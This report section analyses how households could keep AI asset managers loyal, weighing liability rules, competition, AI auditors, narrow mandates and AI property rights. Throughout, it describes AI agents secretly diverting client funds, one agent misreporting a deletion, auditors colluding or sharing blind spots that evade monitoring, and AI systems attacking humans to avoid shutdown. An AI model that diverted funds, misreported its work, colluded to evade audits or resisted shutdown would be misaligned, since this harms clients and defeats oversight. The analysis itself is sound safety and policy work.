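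The duty to account looks more promising. An AI manager can keep complete logs, and Kolt adds that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that would be impossible on people. But a trustee must know what happened in order to account for it. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted some names from its memory, when it had removed them from a stored file but not from the text of the current session. They also cite a finding that the same coding task can use up to 30 times as many tokens on one run as on another, and that models underestimate their token use in advance. If a household asked its manager how much a piece of research would cost, it might get an honest answer that was far too low.

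Cheong and colleagues observe that engineers design today's logs to find bugs rather than to settle legal disputes. They call for records of which company shaped an agent's behaviour at each stage, and of when a company's rules or incentives overrode the user's goals. The second kind would especially help the household, because it could show a judge that the developer's interests had influenced the choice of broker. But it would miss a preference that came from training and that nobody had written down.

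Judges also need a standard for assessing the manager's skill. They can ask what a competent human adviser would have done, drawing on licensing rules, earlier cases and other advisers' testimony. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no such professional standard, and that a high benchmark score does not show what careful conduct would be in a particular case.

The ban on self-dealing requires less of the manager and the judge. The AI does not need to have motives, fear punishment or explain its reasoning, and nobody has to decide what a fair price was. But the ban does need a list of whose gains count as the manager's own. For a human trustee, that might include a spouse or a business partner. For AI managers, a statute could include every company that trains, hosts or sells the system, along with the businesses those companies own. That list would be long but possible to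 check. It would still miss secret kickbacks, favours between copies of the same model, and drift that benefits nobody.

Rules on delegation would be harder to preserve. Kolt explains that in agency law, an agent can usually appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. An AI manager may hire other agents hundreds of times a day, so the household would have to give general permission in advance, and the rule would then do little to limit delegation.

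### How loyal an AI manager should be

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to treating AI agents like human agents. Because an AI agent is software, they would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Payment systems already check who is buying and can limit what an agent spends, and sellers can refuse orders from agents that make too many mistakes. Desai and Riedl think such limits may control software better than the law controls people.

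They criticise Kolt for applying remedies made for humans to AI agents, finding that the remedies fail, and then proposing principles too general for engineers to use. This is only partly fair, since Kolt also discusses specific measures such as identifying agents and logging their activity. The technical limits are also incomplete, because they can stop a manager from spending $1 million without permission but not from paying $100,000 for a loan worth $98,000.

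Desai and Riedl recognise this gap and give the example of a user who tells an agent to buy a record player for less than $450. The agent finds a suitable one for $350. Another seller offers the same record player for $300, but the agent's developer earns a commission from the more expensive seller. The agent has been helpful and stayed within budget, so the user may well be pleased. Desai and Riedl therefore want developers to train AI agents to be loyal as well as helpful, honest and harmless. They note that the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 ranked the instructions of the company deploying a model above the user's, which could let a company's hidden instructions override the user's interests.

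Loyalty to an owner conflicts with safety rules much less than one might expect from the phrase "undivided loyalty". Cheong and colleagues think undivided loyalty could be dangerous, since a perfectly loyal agent might ignore safety rules whenever its user asked. But trust law has never required a trustee to commit crimes for a beneficiary. A developer could likewise train a manager to refuse to help with fraud and still forbid it to favour the developer's broker.

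Desai and Riedl disagree with Kolt on a more basic point. Kolt wants AI agents to consider a wider range of interests and values, rather than be single-mindedly loyal to users. In another version of the record-player example, the agent picks the more expensive seller because that seller opposes cruelty to animals, a value the agent learned in training. Desai and Riedl treat this as a failure of loyalty too. They seem right in the case of a household that lives on its capital. The household might gladly accept a lower return for the sake of animals, but the manager should ask first.

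Desai and Riedl suggest that avoiding conflicts of interest in purchases may be a clear enough goal for developers to build towards and test. They imagine a law that protects companies that can show through rigorous tests that they followed best practice. Such a law would need tests like the bond-quote test described earlier, in which the tester swaps the brokers' names. But legal protection for passing that test would be risky. A manager might treat brokers fairly and still favour the developer when choosing private loans, and the household would have lost its right to sue over conduct that nobody had tested.

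### Making the developer pay

People usually respond to the problem of an AI with nothing to lose by pointing out that its developer has plenty to lose. Desai and Riedl want companies to remain responsible for their AI agents, and cite a Canadian case from 2024 as a warning. Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer that he could get a discount when he could not. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this.

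Kolt would place liability with whoever was best able to prevent the harm and pay for it, which in many cases would be the developer. If agency law were applied carelessly, companies could reduce their liability by controlling their AI systems less, because a principal's liability may depend on how much control it has over the agent. Kolt also worries that if specialised agents had to meet a higher standard, large developers might leave fields such as finance to smaller companies with less money and less reliable products.

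Liability deters a developer only if misconduct comes to light often enough. Let B be the developer's gain from a diversion and c the chance that someone discovers it. If the developer must return B when caught and also pay a penalty F, it gains nothing on average when (1 − c)B = cF, so the penalty must be at least

F = B(1 − c) / c

For a gain of $10,000 and a one in three chance of discovery, the penalty must be $20,000 on top of the money returned. If the chance is only 5%, it must be $190,000. Courts that only restore what the household lost would therefore leave a dishonest developer with a large profit on average. The earlier example of a scheme against a million households would be more likely to be discovered. At a 50% chance, the penalty would only need to equal the gain, which would be $10 billion a year.

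It is also hard to prove who was responsible. Cheong and colleagues explain that when several companies have shaped an agent, the same harm could look from outside like carelessness, recklessness or a deliberate compromise. They point to the European Union's 2024 directive on product liability, which makes companies liable for defective products without proof of fault and eases the burden of proof when the company holds the evidence. An American household might also have accepted terms that put the risk on the customer, as Robinhood's already do.

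The European directive would do little for the household in any case, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as a poor return. A claim over a biased choice of broker would have to rest on the contract, financial regulation or any fiduciary duty that a court recognised. Cheong and colleagues want companies to say when their AI agents are not fiduciaries, much as financial advisers disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers. This would be more honest than using the word "agent" alone, and it would warn the household, but it would not protect the household from a biased choice.

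Drift is even harder for the law to cover. If nobody on the manager's side gained, there is no profit to surrender, and the household would have to prove that the manager was defective or careless. Kolt adds that agency law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm, which may exclude harm from some of an AI's most unexpected actions.

Some households will have no developer worth suing. They may run a free model they downloaded, or use one from a small company that closes long before anyone notices the loss. Even a rich developer that expects to pay for every diversion can prevent only those it can detect. If the AI manager has become more capable than the developer's engineers, they may be little better than the household at checking its work.

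## What could keep managers faithful without the owner's watch

A court can order a developer to repay a household only after somebody has found the loss. A household that loses 1% of its assets a year without noticing needs protection that works sooner and does not depend on its own judgement. Competition from other managers for the household's money might provide that protection, or another AI system might check the manager's transactions. The household could also restrict what its manager may do. Some writers would go further and give AI systems property of their own, so that they had something to lose.

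### Competition among managers

If households can move their money easily, managers that take too much lose customers to managers that take less. In theory, this competition reduces the excess that managers take but does not eliminate it. AI could make the competition more effective. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents may search more easily than people, which can intensify competition between sellers. A household could run a second AI system just to compare managers.

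That system could compare only what managers reveal, so a manager's reputation would depend on its fees, its reported returns and the tone of its letters. Suppose one manager charges a household 0.5% a year and loses another 0.5% through hidden bad deals, while a rival charges 0.3% and loses 1% the same way. The rival looks cheaper, but on $1 million it costs the household $13,000 a year instead of $10,000.

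Rival managers understand the deals that the household can't judge, and a rival might win the household as a customer by exposing a bad deal. But it might also do so by falsely accusing an honest manager, and the household couldn't tell a true accusation from a false one. A firm offer from the rival is more useful. If the manager plans to sell a loan to the developer's fund for $98,000 and a rival offers $99,000 in cash, the household can see which price is higher without knowing what the loan is worth. This works only if rivals hear about the deal in time, and it doesn't tell the household whether to sell the loan at all.

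Rivals may also stop competing. The models that fixed prices in Vending-Bench Arena could email one another, but algorithms can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to do this, and related evidence from petrol stations in Germany, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that an algorithm tries an aggressive move, does badly by chance, and stops trying it. AI managers might similarly learn that if they expose a rival's bad deals, the rival will expose theirs.

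Hadfield and Koh also describe a much bleaker model by the economists Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If the market cannot perfectly distinguish machines that multiply too fast from machines that work properly, the fast multipliers take over, and human consumption falls to zero in every stable outcome. Real households would probably notice their incomes falling long before that and could react. But the model shows that a competitive market can favour the wrong machines when it cannot perfectly tell them apart.

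### How the Maghribi traders disciplined distant agents

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from Muslim Spain, Sicily and North Africa west of Egypt, had a similar problem in the eleventh century. A trader in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could avoid the journey to Palermo by having another trader sell his goods there. That agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The merchant in Fustat would receive a real payment at a plausible price, much like the household whose manager accepts the worse of two quotes.

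Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders kept distant agents honest by forming a coalition. Members hired only other members, shared news of how agents behaved, and refused to rehire anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat later hired agents, those agents could cheat him without damaging their own reputations.

In Greif's model, it is in a merchant's own interest to refuse an agent who has cheated somebody else. An honest agent expects further work from other members and won't risk it for a single dishonest gain. A known cheat has no such work to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

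The same arithmetic applies to AI managers. Suppose a developer earns $5,000 a year in fees from each of 100 households and expects to keep them all for ten more years. Each household is then worth $50,000 to it, ignoring interest. If the developer's AI manager diverts $10,000 from one household, and that household has a 5% chance of finding out, the developer loses an average of only $2,500 in fees. If all 100 households would leave on hearing about the theft, the average loss rises to $250,000, far more than the $10,000 diverted.

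The developer could instead cheat all 100 households and gain $1 million in a year. If each household has an independent 5% chance of noticing, at least one will almost certainly notice, and the developer's expected loss is nearly $5 million. But if all of them would miss the diversion for the same reason, the chance that anyone notices is only 5%, and the expected loss is $250,000, a quarter of the gain. Sharing news greatly increases the developer's loss, but only if at least one household notices the diversion.

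Historians disagree about whether the Maghribi coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, re-examined the evidence, mostly letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue, and argued that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work. The traders made formal partnerships, took disputes to Jewish and Muslim courts, and sometimes appealed to the sultan. In some cases the authorities sent soldiers to make a merchant pay his debts.

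Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders* (2012) that a reputation shared across the group was still particularly important. In the later version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements. Both sides therefore think reputation mattered, and they mainly dispute whether it could work without courts. If it could not, households should expect even less from reputation alone, because a court cannot easily judge an AI manager's work.

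Several conditions for group punishment hold for AI managers. News can reach every household within a day, and the few large developers are all well known. But Edwards and Ogilvie stress that the news must be accurate as well as fast. Maghribi agents also worked as merchants, so the people judging them knew the trade, and a merchant who doubted a price in Palermo could ask others who did business there. Households could check the price of listed shares in the same way, but they might find nobody to ask about a private loan. Households must also be able to change managers cheaply. If changing costs $40,000, a household that hears that a neighbour lost $10,000 may well stay where it is.

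It is also unclear whose reputation is at stake. The developer may replace a model several times a year, and a company with a bad reputation can sell the same model under another brand. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents lack the legal identities and registers that people and companies have. They add that without reliable records, agents might erase or falsify their own histories. They cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived participants can manipulate their records.

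Even a perfect register would raise hard questions, such as whether to blacklist an agent permanently for breaking one contract by accident. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) draw on research showing that informal reputation works well in small communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. They expect an economy run by AI to involve a vast number of dealings between strangers, so they think it will need formal law.

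### AI auditors

Someone has to notice misconduct before anyone can act on it, and an AI auditor could do this. It could read all 50,000 transactions a manager makes each year, and it might also understand them. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring other agents that act with superhuman speed or complexity. The household would then have to trust the auditor, but it could hire several and compare their findings.

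A household could get a very reliable check from several mediocre auditors if their misses are independent. Suppose each auditor misses an improper deal 20% of the time. Two auditors would then both miss it 4% of the time, three would all miss it 0.8% of the time, and ten would all miss it about one time in ten million.

Now suppose that half of each auditor's misses come from a blind spot they all share. One improper deal in ten is of a kind that none of them recognises. Each auditor misses one in nine of the other improper deals independently, so its overall miss rate is still 20%. Let c be the share of improper deals in the blind spot, m the miss rate for the rest and k the number of auditors. The chance that all of them miss a deal is

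c + (1 − c) × mᵏ

With c at 10% and m at one in nine, 10.1% of improper deals get past all three auditors, more than twelve times as many as when their misses were independent. Even with ten auditors, 10% get past all of them. Testing each auditor separately would not reveal the difference, because each still catches four improper deals in five, just as the independent auditors did.

| Number of auditors | All miss it, independent misses | All miss it, shared blind spot |
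|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |

A shared blind spot matters even more if the manager has it too. Suppose the developer's training has made the manager overvalue private loans. An auditor with the same training would overvalue them too and approve every purchase, even if both were honest. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than people's, because companies run copies of the same agent.

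Hiring an AI auditor from a different developer should help, but perhaps less than the household hopes. Guive Assadi writes in *The case for AI property rights* that the most important data for leading AI systems are text from the internet and training material from specialist vendors. So competing developers train on much the same material, and may buy some of it from the same companies.

The household, or a regulator acting for many households, could measure how often two auditors miss the same improper deals. It could give both auditors 200 deals that human experts had already judged improper and count how many both missed. Two independent auditors that each miss 20% of improper deals would both miss about 8 of the 200, while auditors with the shared blind spot described above would both miss about 22. But the test would cover only misconduct that the experts already understood.

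Auditors must also have independent loyalties. An auditor that belongs to the manager's developer would hurt its own company by reporting a biased choice of broker, and one that belongs to another company might accept money to stay silent. Suppose an auditor earns $3,000 a year from each of 10,000 households, or $30 million in all, and would lose ten years of that income if it were caught lying. Risking $300 million for a $4,000 bribe concerning one household would be foolish. But if the manager diverts $10,000 a year from every household, the manager's side gains $100 million a year and can offer the auditor $40 million. The auditor would then gain on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure is above 13%.

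One remedy is to reward auditors for what they find. If proving a $10,000 diversion earned the auditor more than $10,000, the manager's side could not profitably bribe the auditor to hide it. A penalty on the developer could pay for the reward. Such a reward would encourage false accusations, so somebody would have to decide which ones were true. Judging an accusation is easier than searching 50,000 transactions, but the household cannot do it and a court might struggle to.

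Two copies of one model might collude without a bribe if they had the same aims. Hadfield and Koh mention research showing that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in situations where people would betray each other. Assadi doubts that AI systems will coordinate so perfectly. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that two parties still have trouble reaching a deal when each knows things the other doesn't and neither can commit to keeping its word. A manager and an auditor with different aims would have both problems, and no court would enforce a bargain to deceive a client. His argument gives owners some reason to hope that an auditor from a different developer than the manager's would stay honest, but it does not apply to copies with the same aims.

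### Narrow mandates

A household that cannot check complicated deals could forbid them. It might allow only funds that track a published index, a standard list of companies weighted by size. As calculated earlier, it could then detect a 1% leak in about a year. Auditors are also more reliable with simple assets because they have fewer kinds of deal to misunderstand.

A narrow mandate costs the household some return. Suppose a manager with a wide mandate earns 7% and diverts 1%, leaving 6%. Index funds that earn 6.2% and lose 0.1% would leave slightly more, 6.1%, and be much easier to check. But if unrestricted AI managers could earn 20%, the household would do better with a wide mandate even if its manager took a quarter of the return. It would keep 15% a year and turn $1 million into about $4 million in ten years, while index funds earning 7% would produce about $2 million. Narrow mandates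 are therefore most attractive when AI managers have little extra skill to offer.

Millidge, who compared humans to the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, doubts that anyone can really index a fast-changing economy. An index lists established companies, while much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones. Even now, nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley. New companies in fast-growing fields may need so little outside money that they never offer investors a large stake. People who invest in them through pension funds and other intermediaries have to pay each intermediary.

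If Millidge is right, a narrow mandate could cost more than a disloyal manager. Suppose the whole economy's capital grows at 7% a year but established companies grow at only 5%. After 40 years, $1 million in the index would become $7 million, compared with $10.3 million for the household whose manager earned 7% and diverted 1% of the assets each year. The real gap might be smaller because an index eventually adds new companies that list their shares, but by then those companies' early owners have taken much of the gain.

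A household could split its money between two mandates. If it needs $30,000 a year to live on and index funds earn 5%, it could put $600,000 into them and give the manager more freedom with the other $400,000. If the manager diverted 1% of that $400,000 each year, the household would lose $4,000, and even a disastrous loss there would not threaten its basic income. The household would still miss some, but not all, of the growth that Millidge describes.

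A spending cap on each transaction prevents a sudden large loss but does little against 50,000 losses of 20 cents. A cap on the total amount traded in a year does more. If the manager may trade only $100,000 a year, trading at prices 2% worse than fair would lose the household $2,000. To lose the household $10,000, the manager would have to accept prices 10% worse than fair, which an auditor or a rival could spot more easily. But an honest manager might use up its yearly cap just before a crisis in which it needed to sell.

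Delays give others time to object. If every private loan had to wait a week, auditors could examine it and rivals could make better offers. But some good deals would disappear in that week, and prices might move, so a household would not want to delay ordinary share trades. A delay also achieves nothing unless someone who understands the deal looks at it.

Human approval has a similar weakness. The household could require its approval for any deal above $20,000 and any kind of deal the manager had not made before. This would help to stop a $10,000 loan from becoming a precedent for much larger ones, because the household would at least learn that the manager's mandate was widening. But the household would often have to rely on the manager's own explanation of why the deal was good.

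Human review can even make decisions worse. In Hadfield and Koh's model, several decision-makers review the same choice in turn, and each may correct an error or introduce one. The best order depends on each reviewer's chance of correcting an error divided by the chance of introducing one, and the reviewer with the highest ratio should go last. A household that catches 5% of improper transactions and wrongly rejects 2% of proper ones has a ratio of 2.5. An AI auditor that catches 80% and wrongly rejects 1% has a ratio of 80, so it should review last.

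That result holds for questions with a known right answer, such as whether a price is fair, but does not cover decisions that depend on what the owner wants, such as whether to sell the family farm. A household could sensibly leave prices to the auditors and make its own decisions about borrowing, long commitments and irreplaceable property.

Governments could also set limits on all AI managers. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents in fields such as finance might need something like a professional licence, and might have to trade only on approved platforms that allow monitoring. Households would then not have to write their own rules, but millions of managers would have the same restrictions, so a mistake in the rules would affect all their clients at once.

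### Managers with property of their own

The proposal to give AI systems property responds to a different danger, that they might attack humans or seize everything humans own. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think today's law makes such a conflict more likely. A company can switch off or reprogram an AI system whose goals differ from the company's, so a capable system has a reason to attack first, and humans have a reason to attack before it does.

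Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with made-up numbers. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, but both get more if neither attacks than if both do.

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI system could then exchange a new vaccine for computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

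This sum gives future gains the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. Trade is worth more than attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. A system that makes thousands of exchanges a year could easily meet that condition, but one that trades once a year probably could not.

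Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could remain valuable long after AI systems are better at everything, because an AI system busy with more valuable work might still pay people to maintain its servers. They accept that their argument fails if human work loses all value to AI systems. Selling land and other resources would postpone the problem only until the AI systems had bought what they wanted. The argument is therefore weakest for the household in this report, which has no wages and lives on its capital.

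Assadi tries to protect people who do no useful work. He asks why the other 49 American states don't change the constitution and divide up Alaska's wealth of about $1 trillion. They could certainly win a war against Alaska, but everyone would then fear being next, and people who fear losing their property stop working and investing. Assadi points to Russia after the 1917 revolution, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories and industrial output fell by about 80%.

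Assadi argues that AI systems with property of their own would have the same fear. If stronger systems robbed humans for being useless, the less capable ones would expect the same treatment once newer models replaced them. The argument requires many AI systems with different abilities that gradually become part of the human economy, because a single system that could quickly outgrow everyone else would have nobody to fear.

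In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan objected that AI systems might draw a clear line between those that do useful work and those that do none, and take property only from the second group. Assadi replied that any system may one day be in the second group. Filan also pointed out that robbing other AI systems could be more tempting than robbing Alaska, because the winners could run copies of themselves on the computers they seized. Assadi answered that the victims could destroy their computers first.

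Assadi suggests that developers could train AI systems to hand over their wages. Filan found it odd to rely on property rights in that case, since developers who could do that could presumably also train the systems not to rob anyone. Assadi thinks the first systems will be easy to align but later generations may drift, and he wants property rights in place by then.

Filan also argued that people kill pigs even though they may one day depend on the restraint of stronger beings themselves, so fear of being treated the same way does not seem to stop them. Assadi replied that animals cannot understand trade or respect others' property, and that until recently hardly anyone had imagined being at the mercy of AI. Filan answered that most people who work on AI risk do think about this, yet still eat meat.

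Filan's most worrying objection is that if one AI system robs humans, others could become more likely to do so. If each system has a 0.5% chance of robbing humans, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 100 independent systems will do it, and the chance rises with more systems. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AI systems might police one another. He estimated the risk of something like extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

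### Whether a stake in property would stop a hidden leak

A seizure makes others fear being next only if they can see it. If the other states divided up Alaska, investors around the world would know the same day. But a manager that pays slightly too much for bonds alarms nobody, so it sets no precedent and gives other AI systems no reason to work less or hide their assets. It also has no reason to weaken the courts and registers that Assadi wants to preserve.

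Salib and Goldstein's argument has a similar gap. Without a contract, a buyer in their example gets 5 by taking the goods and not paying. With a contract, the seller sues and the buyer gets only 2, which is less than the 3 from an honest exchange. But the seller can sue only after noticing the breach. If c is the chance of that, cheating is worth

5(1 − c) + 2c = 5 − 3c

This is less than 3 only when c is above two-thirds. A seller always notices a missing payment, so ordinary contracts work. A household with a 5% chance of noticing a bad deal is far below that threshold. The leak also does not end the relationship, as an attack would, so the manager can take a little from every exchange and still collect the long-run gains from trade.

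Assadi does not claim that AI systems would respect every property right. Filan asked him about Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans, which Assadi described as a partly forced sale of most of their land in return for tools and farm training. He called it economically rational but said, "I'm not saying it was just." If openly taking part of a weaker group's property can be rational, taking 1% a year in secret is even easier to explain.

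Part of the proposal could even harm the household. Assadi argues that companies would have a commercial reason to align AI systems that earned wages, because only aligned systems would choose to pay their developers back. But such a system would be loyal to its developer and not necessarily to the household, as the example of the developer's broker showed.

If AI systems owned property and newer models eventually replaced them, the older systems would also become owners who could not check their managers. They would have the motive, money and ability to secure reliable auditors, honest registers and strict rules against self-dealing. Assadi notes that a man selling ice cream on the beach is safe from Amazon although he understands little of how it works. Households might similarly benefit from protections that AI owners built for themselves, provided those protections also covered human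 owners.

If AI managers owned property, owners would also have something to claim. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems with assets could be fined in proportion to their misconduct, or barred from certain kinds of business, as a dishonest lawyer loses a licence. They would also deny AI systems broad privacy rights, and might require them to disclose information to regulators and log how they use computing power. Hadfield and Koh add that courts would need the power to seize an AI system's assets. Insurers could then write a bond for the manager itself and recover their payments from it without pursuing its developer.

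The amount at risk would have to be large. A manager that can divert $10,000 and has a 5% chance of being caught must stand to lose $200,000 in all, by the same calculation as for penalties on developers. A system that had saved for years might have that much, but a new one would not. A system that did not care about money would not be deterred. If the household's chance of catching its manager fell to 1%, the manager would have to put up $1 million, as much as the household owns.
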